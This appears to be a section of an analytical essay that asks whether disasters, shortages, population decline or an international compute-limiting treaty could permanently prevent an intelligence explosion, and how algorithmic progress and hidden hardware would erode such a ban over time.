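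Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same arithmetic to a different problem. They imagine several people who all care about the common good and independently decide whether to go ahead with a project. The project would do harm, but each person's estimate of its value contains a random error. If each has a chance p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, p is about 16 per cent, so with four people the chance is about 50 per cent. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

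The curse does not depend on greed or recklessness, so a ban could fail even if every actor wanted what was best for the world and nearly all of them thought the ban was right. Bostrom and his co-authors give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them chose to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

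In this model, p is a chance per decision, so it becomes a yearly failure rate only if actors keep reconsidering. They probably would over a long ban, because governments change and each new leader could revisit the question.

Both calculations assume that the actors are independent. If all 50 relied on the same evidence and reasoning, so that they either all complied or all broke out together, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent, the same as for a single actor. Real groups would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year out of 50, and each actor has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out in a crisis year and no chance in other years. Each actor's long-run average is still 0.1 per cent a year. The chance that at least one actor breaks out is 92 per cent in a crisis year, which averages about 1.8 per cent a year instead of 4.9. The risk is lower because the breakouts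 cluster in the same years, and one breakout is enough to end a ban.

A crisis can affect many actors at once. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war began, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists had also kept quiet for similar reasons. A shared shock like this lowers the yearly risk only if each actor's average chance of breaking out stays the same. If the war creates a temptation that would not otherwise have existed, the yearly risk rises.

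Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that actors can also reduce the curse by sharing their evidence, deferring to the group's judgement, or demanding stronger reasons before acting when many others could act too. These methods all depend on voluntary restraint, and an actor who wants superintelligence for its own advantage has no reason to adopt them. Sharing evidence is also difficult if the actors don't know who the others are or if the evidence is dangerous.

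The same arithmetic can also favour a ban. Bostrom and his co-authors include cases in which any one member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Suppose a treaty could be repealed only if all 50 parties agreed, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance of repeal would be about 0.5 per cent. But the unanimity rule would not stop an actor from ignoring the treaty.

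Independence is valuable among safeguards, even though it is undesirable among people who might break out. Eubanks describes someone storing data on a hard drive that has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. If the owner adds one independent drive every year and replaces any that fail, the data has a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Losing it would require every drive to fail in the same year, which becomes less likely with each new copy. A ban might likewise rely on separate inspectors, chip controls and protections for whistleblowers, with more added over time. But Eubanks also shows that any constant chance of a disaster that destroys every copy at once makes eventual loss certain. If one government paid for all the safeguards, its collapse would be such a disaster.

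The number of actors may also change. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each of many actors could use a technology that would end it. In one version of the model, the civilisation has an even chance of surviving 600 years if the number of actors stays constant, but only about 190 years if the number grows by 1 per cent a year. The same growth would make little difference to the example with 50 actors, because that ban would probably fail before many more actors had been added.

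### Lapses, repairs and breakout time

All these calculations treat a failure of the obstacle as final, but under the persistence requirement a lapse allows an intelligence explosion only if it lasts longer than the breakout time.

Suppose a ban lapses once every 20 years on average, and people take an average of one year to restore it. Assume also that the lengths of the lapses follow an exponential distribution, so a lapse that has lasted five years is as likely to end in the next month as one that has lasted a week. The chance that a lapse lasts longer than the breakout time B is exp(−B/D), where D is the average length of a lapse. If the breakout time is ten years, this chance is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000, and a fatal lapse occurs about once in 440,000 years. If the breakout time is two years, the chance is 13.5 per cent, and a fatal lapse occurs about once in 150 years.

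If humanity's risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the ban with a ten-year breakout time has a 99.8 per cent chance of outlasting humanity, even though it repeatedly breaks down. With a two-year breakout time, the chance is about 13 per cent. A ban that often breaks down can therefore still be effective, as long as breakout is slow and repair is quick.

The figure of 440,000 years depends heavily on the assumptions. Either halving the breakout time or doubling the average length of a lapse reduces it to about 3,000 years. The exponential distribution also makes very long lapses extremely rare, which may be unrealistic for political institutions. If one lapse in a hundred were never repaired, because the alliance behind the ban had broken up for good, a fatal lapse would occur about once every 2,000 years, however long the breakout time was.

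Ten years may also be far too long for a breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This end point is closer to AI+ than to superintelligence, so the whole process might take longer. But with a breakout time of 18 months, the lapses in the example would be fatal about once every 90 years. Breakout time also may not stay fixed. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the time the lagging country would need to catch up with the paused leader falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over two years, because computing power keeps growing.

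Breakout time also depends on where an obstacle stops the process. Chalmers notes that defeaters can arise on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. A ban that permitted AI+ and prohibited only AI++ would leave much less work for anyone who broke it than a ban that stopped development before human-level AI.

The calculation also assumes that work done during a lapse is lost each time the ban is restored. If a group keeps its results instead, it gets about one year of unrestricted work every 20 years and would complete a ten-year project in a little over 200 years rather than 440,000.

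## How long do disasters and shortages last?

The failure rates so far have been illustrative. For disasters, people have tried to estimate how long recovery would take, usually by asking how survivors would repair the damage. Estimates range from a few decades to tens of thousands of years. An obstacle's geographic reach matters as much as its duration, because if a disaster spares one advanced region, people there can continue developing AI.

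### Extinction

Human extinction would prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, though only in a trivial sense, because no one would be left to start one. The exception would be if AI systems caused the extinction and outlived us, since they might go on to build more intelligent successors. Another species could in principle evolve and invent computers while the Earth remains habitable, which may be for another billion years or so, but humans would have no part in that.

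### Collapse, with and without recovery

In a collapse, people survive but can no longer make most industrial technology. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion or only postpones it depends on whether their descendants ever rebuild.

Luisa Rodriguez made one of the most detailed estimates of how long recovery would take. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and later published it with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She assumes that survivors lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She argues that farming would probably return quickly if the climate allowed it, because several regions developed it independently soon after the last glacial period. Industry would take longer, since it has arisen only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming began.

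A single case is weak evidence of how long the wait would usually be, so Rodriguez estimates the average under two assumptions. If Britain industrialised when we should have expected, the average wait after the start of farming is 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised that soon, the average is about 90,000 years.

Survivors would not be starting from scratch, however. Rodriguez guesses how much each difference would speed up or slow down a second industrialisation:

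| What would differ the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, set against depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years if the first industrialisation was typical, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it was lucky.

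Most of the speed comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method. Rodriguez points out that many of these have lasted for centuries, but calls this part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, the two ranges become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years and 10,000 to 165,000 years.

She has firmer evidence about knowledge and equipment. Of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have extremely dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Seed vaults in many places hold traditional crop varieties. Leftover objects would also save time. The first precise metal screw thread took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but anyone who found one in a ruined workshop could use it to cut more.

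People sometimes lose skills even when they can still see what those skills produced. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete after the Romans and didn't recover the technique until 1824, although the Pantheon was standing the whole time. The inhabitants of one Pacific archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes. Rodriguez replies that neither society had modern books. But she accepts that books don't teach everything a surgeon or scientist knows, and that small groups tend to lose skills because few pupils surpass their teachers.

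Whether the population would recover is also uncertain. Rodriguez's research, as reported in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), suggests that as few as 300 survivors could restore humanity's numbers. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* objects that nothing guarantees a rebound, since the rapid growth of the last few centuries may have been unusual. But birth rates have generally fallen as countries grew richer, so poor survivors might have more children than people do now.

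Other estimates are shorter, mainly because they assume a shallower collapse. In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools and buildings and would probably include a few organic chemists. He expects them to industrialise again, perhaps after centuries.

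Haydn Belfield, another researcher on global catastrophes, thinks an irrecoverable collapse is unlikely but does not rule it out. He is more interested in which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems would affect whether anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

Humanity would probably recover before going extinct, even if recovery were very slow. Rodriguez uses an estimate, based on how long our genus has survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. At that rate, she puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent. Her method is equivalent to the earlier formula for whether extinction or the failure of a ban comes first, and it gives about 84 per cent even if recovery takes 165,000 years. But under a looser limit of one in 14,000, based on our species alone, a recovery that takes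 33,000 years would have less than a one in three chance of coming before extinction.

A collapse would probably be permanent only if something blocked recovery altogether. By the time Rodriguez published her draft, she had become more worried that climate change might do this. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, survivors might stagnate for millennia, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

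Survivors might also reject the technology that had ruined their ancestors. Rodriguez doubts that every group would keep giving up its obvious benefits, and enforcing a ban would take weapons and surveillance that themselves require advanced technology. Her argument is weaker if survivors reject only AI. A society that refused to build machines that design their own successors would give up much less, because it could still have electricity, antibiotics and tractors.

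A collapse would also have to happen everywhere to prevent an intelligence explosion permanently. Wiblin and Harris report Rodriguez's finding that catastrophes often leave some regions largely untouched. If one of those regions kept its engineers and chip factories, it would hardly matter how long the rest of the world took to recover.

### Could survivors industrialise without easy coal?

Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, worries that survivors might know enough for a second industrial revolution but not have enough accessible coal, oil and gas. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes him on industrialising without these fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

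The main difficulty is heat. Survivors could generate electricity with windmills and water wheels, but they would also need very high temperatures to smelt metal, make glass and concrete, and produce artificial fertiliser. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can drive some industrial processes, but Dartnell, quoted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, says it is hard to reach the temperature of a blast furnace with them, which leaves few good options except burning something.

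A society rebuilding without fossil fuels could use wood instead. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* discusses Dartnell's example of Brazil, which has a charcoal industry. Rodriguez notes that charcoal is renewable and burns hotter than coal, and that coal replaced it in the industrial revolution because coal was easier to get. But forests grow slowly, and Dartnell thinks wood and renewable electricity together would work only for a fairly small population. A small population might be able to make iron and glass but still lack enough specialists for an advanced chip industry.

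Rodriguez also replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018 one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Survivors could reach this coal without deep shafts, although at first they would have to dig it without modern machinery. Most survivors would live nowhere near such a mine, but only one group has to industrialise for the obstacle to end.

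Rodriguez's reply works for a collapse in the near future, but it would be weaker after another few centuries of mining or after several collapses. She thinks the remaining resources might support one recovery or a few, but is much less confident that they could support many. Repeated collapses could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, even if people could recover from a single collapse.

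### Losing the chip factories

A much smaller disaster could interrupt AI without affecting farms or libraries. The company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, where a war or an earthquake could destroy its factories.

TSMC's expansion abroad gives some idea of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip factories. The company announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. For that one factory, TSMC used a process it had already perfected at home, and it had experienced Taiwanese staff to help and all its suppliers still in business. Replacing the whole Taiwanese industry after a war would be harder, especially if many of the engineers had died. But governments facing an emergency might build faster than a company that still had other factories to rely on.

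Recovery would take longer if a disaster also destroyed the specialised suppliers and the existing stock of AI chips, because builders would have to restore the suppliers as well as the factories. Nobody would have AI chips to use in the meantime.

If the world lost only the Taiwanese factories, companies and governments would keep the chips they already owned, so the loss would slow down only those who needed more. Scher and colleagues think supply chain bottlenecks become more likely to ease over time. If so, the same disaster would cause a shorter interruption in twenty years than it would now.

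### Shortages of power, memory and money

Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they exhaust some resource, such as energy. Bacteria in a dish, for example, stop multiplying when they have used up their food. An intelligence explosion could end the same way, but he doubts that this would happen early. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last, and he thinks AI+ systems would probably find new ways to use energy. The supply also only has to last until the process reaches superintelligence.

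His argument is less helpful for the period before AI+, when people have to find the resources themselves. Shortages in that period usually end because scarcity raises prices. If memory chips become expensive, AI companies can outbid phone makers for them, engineers can design models that need less memory, and manufacturers have a reason to build more factories. Outbidding other buyers can happen within weeks, while a new factory takes years. Electricity shortages end in much the same way. Companies can move to places with spare power or build their own generators, and buy chips that do more work per unit of energy.

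To stop everyone, a shortage would have to halt the growth of computing power, not just slow it, and then outlast people's efforts to manage with less.

Better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. If improved methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a project that needed a thousand times more computation than anyone had would become possible in ten years without any new chips. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a severe chip shortage would slow the research that could end it.

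Funding can run out much faster than electricity. If investors lost confidence, companies might cancel data centres and dismiss researchers within months. But the published methods and most of the chips would survive, and creditors could sell the chips cheaply. A government or a richer company could then resume the work at a lower cost. A financial crash would prevent an intelligence explosion only if nobody with enough money ever became interested again.

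### A shrinking population

A falling population is a more serious candidate for a lasting obstacle, because it needs no treaty or enforcement and could affect almost the whole world. In many economic models, growth depends on people having new ideas, so fewer people means fewer ideas. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens to growth in these models if the population keeps falling.

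In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If knowledge is now growing at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate η, then after t years knowledge grows at a rate g × exp(−ηt). Over all future time this adds up to g/η, which is finite, so knowledge can never exceed exp(g/η) times its present level. If both rates are 1 per cent a year, the limit is about 2.7 times the present level. An obstacle with a shrinking failure rate can last for ever for the same mathematical reason.

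Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows, the limit is lower, and income per person levels off at only 60 to 90 per cent above today's. He calculates that knowledge would get halfway to its limit in 85 to about 250 years, depending on the model. Those figures match his formulas if the population shrinks by half a per cent a year. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, they give roughly 50 to 100 years.

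If superintelligence required more knowledge than Jones's limit allows, people would never build it. But the limit applies to the average productivity of a whole economy, and a single field can progress much faster than the average. AI research also employs a tiny share of the population, so its workforce could keep growing for a long time while the population shrank.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson estimates how much innovation would happen before such a pause. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which doubles about every 24 years, and that in 30 years the economy suddenly starts to shrink along with the population. If D is the economy's doubling time before the decline and H is its halving time afterward, the total innovation during the endless decline equals what continued growth would have produced in D × log₂(1 + H/D)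 years. With an average of 1.48 children per woman, the population halves about every 60 years, and the formula gives 43 years. Adding the first 30 years gives as much innovation as about 73 years of continued growth. Other plausible birth rates give between about 58 and 92 years.

A population usually keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after its birth rate falls below replacement level, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains in Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. After that, it could shrink quickly. Spears and Geruso (2023) argue in *With a Whimper* that birth rates already normal in much of the world would cause a faster and deeper decline than most people realise. Their published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, describes a fall to a few hundred million people over a few centuries.

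Jones's result depends on the population continuing to fall. In his model, even a small population keeps producing ideas if it stays constant, and knowledge then grows without limit, although more and more slowly. A decline that stopped at 300 million people would therefore delay further progress, perhaps for a very long time, but would not cap it. If the population never stopped falling, people would go extinct. At 1 per cent a year, eight billion people would be reduced to one in about 2,300 years. So a falling population can be a permanent obstacle only by leading to extinction, or by leaving people so few and so poor that something else wipes them out.

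Hanson expects the decline to end long before that. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts it will last several centuries, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, have grown enough to reverse it. Even a small group could reverse the decline. If ten million people grew by 2 per cent a year while the other eight billion shrank by 1 per cent, world population would reach its lowest point, about 1.6 billion, after 200 years. This assumes that the group's descendants keep their way of life and their birth rate for about eight generations, which is far from certain.

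In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson argues that even after growth resumed, innovation would not fully recover until the economy had regained its previous size, and that recovery might take longer if people had lost the habit of innovating. He also expects the new majority to discard many modern values and inventions. The people who ended the decline might not want to build superintelligence, though their descendants might.

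AI could solve this problem much earlier. Both Jones and Hanson recognise that machines could replace the missing researchers, and the machines would not have to match humans at everything. If the population fell by 1 per cent a year, each remaining researcher would need to become only 1 per cent more productive each year to keep total research effort constant, or about 2.7 times as productive after a century. Hanson thought it would be quite a challenge to develop cheap human-level AI before the pause. But AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, decades before he expects the decline to begin.

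Population decline is therefore unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion if AI development continues. It could matter far more after a long ban on using machines in research. By the time the ban collapsed, there might be far fewer people able to resume the work, which could prolong the delay without any enforcement.

| Obstacle | How long it might last | Whom it affects | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
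| Human extinction | For ever | Everyone except any AI systems that survive | Nothing |
| Collapse without recovery | Until extinction | Everyone, unless a region keeps its industry | Nothing before extinction |
| Collapse with recovery | Decades to tens of thousands of years, possibly longer | Everyone, unless a region keeps its industry | Surviving knowledge, leftover goods and population growth |
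| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Probably five years or more | Anyone who needs new advanced chips | New factories elsewhere |
| Loss of all AI chips and their supply chain | Longer than the loss of the factories alone | Anyone who needs AI chips | Rebuilding the supply chain |
| Shortage of power, memory or money | Usually months or years | Mainly those who can't pay higher prices | Substitution, efficiency, new supply or new investors |
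| Falling population | Perhaps several centuries | Most of the world, but not groups with high birth rates | AI that does research, or the growth of those groups |

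## Why does a deliberate halt become harder to maintain?

A disaster stops AI development until people replace what it destroyed, but a ban leaves the engineers and most of the chips in place. The ban works only while its limits keep superintelligence out of reach, and those limits can become less effective even if every government complies.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is specific enough to show how a halt becomes harder to maintain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their plan relies on a coalition led by the United States and China.

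### What the draft treaty restricts

Scher and colleagues would limit the computation used to train AI systems, because inspectors can measure it. They would prefer to limit what the systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They count computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Keeps new models well below the level that might be dangerous |
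| Approval and monitoring of training above 10²² operations | Shows inspectors what medium-sized models can do and whether anyone is using new methods |
| No further training above 10²³ operations on existing models | Prevents large improvements to models that people already have |
| No more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Makes a forbidden training run very slow on hidden hardware |
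| No research into better general training methods or AI chips | Keeps the other limits from becoming obsolete |

Some companies had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ operations by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times as many. Scher and colleagues don't think models of that size are dangerous. They chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and it leaves some room for methods to improve.

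The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could do medium-sized training in secret, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical. Any larger set of chips would have to be at a declared site, where inspectors could check its use.

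AI improves as developers use more computation and find better methods. A treaty that limited only computation would still allow better methods, so the draft treaty also restricts research. It would still let people run existing models and develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

### How better methods weaken the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years, which 16 H100s can perform in a week.

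To keep the original level of protection, the coalition would have to cut every limit to a third each year. The limit of 16 chips would fall to five after one year and to one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a project that needs 10,000 now would need about 100 after 4.2 years, which would make it much harder to find.

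More actors could also afford to violate the halt over time. At 2025 prices, the 1,600 H100s needed to perform 10²⁴ operations in a week cost about $50 million. The same result would later need only 16 chips and half a million dollars. A ban that at first restrained a few governments and large companies would then have to restrain thousands of smaller groups, each of which adds to the chance that somebody violates it.

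A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today is not superintelligent, so the limits start with a margin. If superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ in 8.4 years and a week's work on 16 H100s in 12.6 years. Nobody knows the real figure, but a starting requirement ten times larger would add only about two years.

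Much of the margin may already be gone. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, chief architect of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most a hundred times the treaty's limit. If methods kept improving threefold a year, by early 2031 16 H100s could train such a model in two years, and by 2035 they could do it in a week.

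In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have taken more.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would not weaken as training became more efficient, because a model that reached the forbidden loss would break the rule however little computation it took. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science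 problems. A model could therefore become more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model they haven't found, whereas a large data centre is hard to hide.

The treaty's procedures make it difficult to keep lowering the limits. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto. The veto would prevent either country from raising the limits alone, but it would also let either one weaken the treaty by refusing to lower them.

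### How fast do methods improve?

In a 2026 essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calculates how quickly a rogue actor could catch up with a leader who had paused. He relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an actor with 10 per cent of the leader's computation would take a little over two years to develop the tenfold more efficient methods it needs. An actor with 1 per cent would take about four and a half years, though the study's margin of error, from five to 14 months per halving, means this could range from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

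That study compared how well hundreds of language models predicted text. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), combined results from many tests into a single capability score for each model. Its method depends on separating the effect of computation from the effect of better methods:

1. Take a family of models trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation, and measure how much the score rises with computation.
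2. Use that relationship to work out how much of the improvement in leading models their extra computation can explain.
3. Attribute the rest to better methods.

The score is C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used, k is the benefit from more computation and b is the quality of the methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

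If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, Carlsmith's rogue actor would catch up in about 1.3 years with 10 per cent of the leader's computation, and in 2.6 years with 1 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because k differed so much between the three families. The full range runs from no improvement, in which case the actor never catches up, to a fiftyfold yearly fall, in which case it needs only 14 months even with 1 per cent.

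| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computation | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Illustration | 24 years | 48 years |
| 1.5-fold | Illustration | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| 2.8-fold | The 2024 study, used by Carlsmith | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

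The last column also gives the time until a run of 10²² operations matches today's 10²⁴, since both require a hundredfold improvement.

Most other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three that imply halving times of six to eight months, one of which infers the rate from the falling price of using AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that part of the measured progress may come from better training data.

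Copying a known capability may be faster than reaching it for the first time, because a follower knows that it is possible and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for the rate in its title, which would close a hundredfold gap in about 14 months. A commenter thought a rate of 16× to 26× was more reasonable, but that the method still overestimated the rate. But copying can take a follower only as far as the leader had already gone, so if the leader paused before superintelligence, the follower would have to make the remaining progress itself.

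### What nobody can take back

A treaty could stop companies from publishing new methods, but it couldn't make people forget the old ones. It also couldn't recall models whose developers have released the weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many with released weights. They accept that governments can't prevent people from using these models, so their draft treaty instead limits further training to 10²³ operations. But 16 H100 chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

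Governments can recover chips more easily than files because they can trace chip sales and inspect buildings. The draft would still leave many small sets of chips in private hands. To prevent people from combining these into a large set, it restricts fast connections between them and research into training across many sites.

Existing AI systems could also help improve their successors. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored. By April 2026 the organisers had credited AI agents with four recent contributions. Methods from the contest can matter at much larger scales, and one of them, Muon, has since been used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR cautions that the agents may have known some of the relevant ideas from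 their training data, so the contest doesn't prove that they can make original discoveries.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That has changed. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computation, but AI's contribution could still be large.

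If existing models can do AI research, inspectors have to check how people use them as well as what new models people train. Scher and colleagues expect use to be much harder to check than training. A conversation with a model about training methods needs far less hardware than a training run, and might look much like ordinary programming.

### What could slow the erosion

All the measured rates of progress come from a period when companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. A halt would stop much of that hiring and buying. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on AI and have less computation for experiments, although he notes that AI systems doing research could have the opposite effect.

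Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how much each input matters. In it, the speed of progress is proportional to L^0.55 × E^0.45, where L is research labour by people or machines and E is the computation available for experiments. If a halt left secret projects with a tenth of the industry's labour and a hundredth of its computation, progress would run at about 3.5 per cent of its normal speed under this formula. A hundredfold improvement that would have taken 4.2 years would then take about 118.

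The improvement would take 33 years if AI systems brought the labour back to its original level, and a little over nine years if they raised it to ten times that level. Nobody has tested the formula under such extreme conditions, and AI labour also needs chips. But the formula suggests that restricting computation could greatly slow the search for better methods, and that AI systems doing research could undo much of the slowdown.

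Some methods also help much more when developers have a lot of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Combined, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times as efficient. They estimated that untested improvements added less than another factor of ten. The total is less than a hundredfold gain from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

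They attribute most of the difference to gains that grow with scale. The most important was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. On this account, much of the apparent progress in methods happened because developers kept using more computation, which increased the benefit of a few large discoveries.

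A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. That slower rate would help a treaty that limits computation, because the hundredfold margin between its two main limits would last 11 years instead of four. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and far less computation than 10²² operations. A secret project near the treaty's limits would be large enough to benefit from many methods that make little difference at the smallest scales.

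The same evidence makes a research ban look weak on its own. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes it as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would not work without also limiting computation. Algorithms' dependence on scale also offers little protection once an actor has a large data centre and AI systems that can do research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this dependence would probably only slightly slow an explosion driven by better software alone.

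A limit on individual training runs would also miss most of the computation used for research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of the total, and so recommends capping all the computation a company uses for research.

Hidden chips will also wear out. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, and their treaty would track every new one. If half the hidden chips fail every four years and nobody can replace them, the stock loses about 16 per cent of its capacity each year. If methods improve by less than 19 per cent a year, the remaining chips can achieve less each year, and the ban becomes easier to maintain. If methods improve threefold each year, the remaining chips can achieve about 2.5 times as much each year despite the losses.

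This is one way the failure rate of a ban could fall over time, as permanent prevention requires. It depends on nobody building a secret chip factory or finding a way to use ordinary computers instead. Owners also replace chips partly because newer ones are better, so carefully stored chips might last much longer than a few years.

### Is there a minimum amount of computation?

Methods can't improve forever if every capability needs some minimum amount of computation. felipecalerof suggests that governments might be able to maintain a slowdown until methods approach this limit. The overhang, the unused progress built up during the slowdown, would then stop growing.

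Whether that would make a ban permanent depends on how high the minimum is. If training superintelligence always took at least 10²⁶ operations, 16 H100s would need 200 years to do it, and the chip limit would never have to fall. If the minimum were 10²⁰, the same chips could do it in under two hours. Governments would then have to control knowledge, or nearly every computer, for as long as anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

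Nobody knows the minimum, but Scher and colleagues see signs that current methods are far above it. Today's models need much more data than people do to learn, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible.

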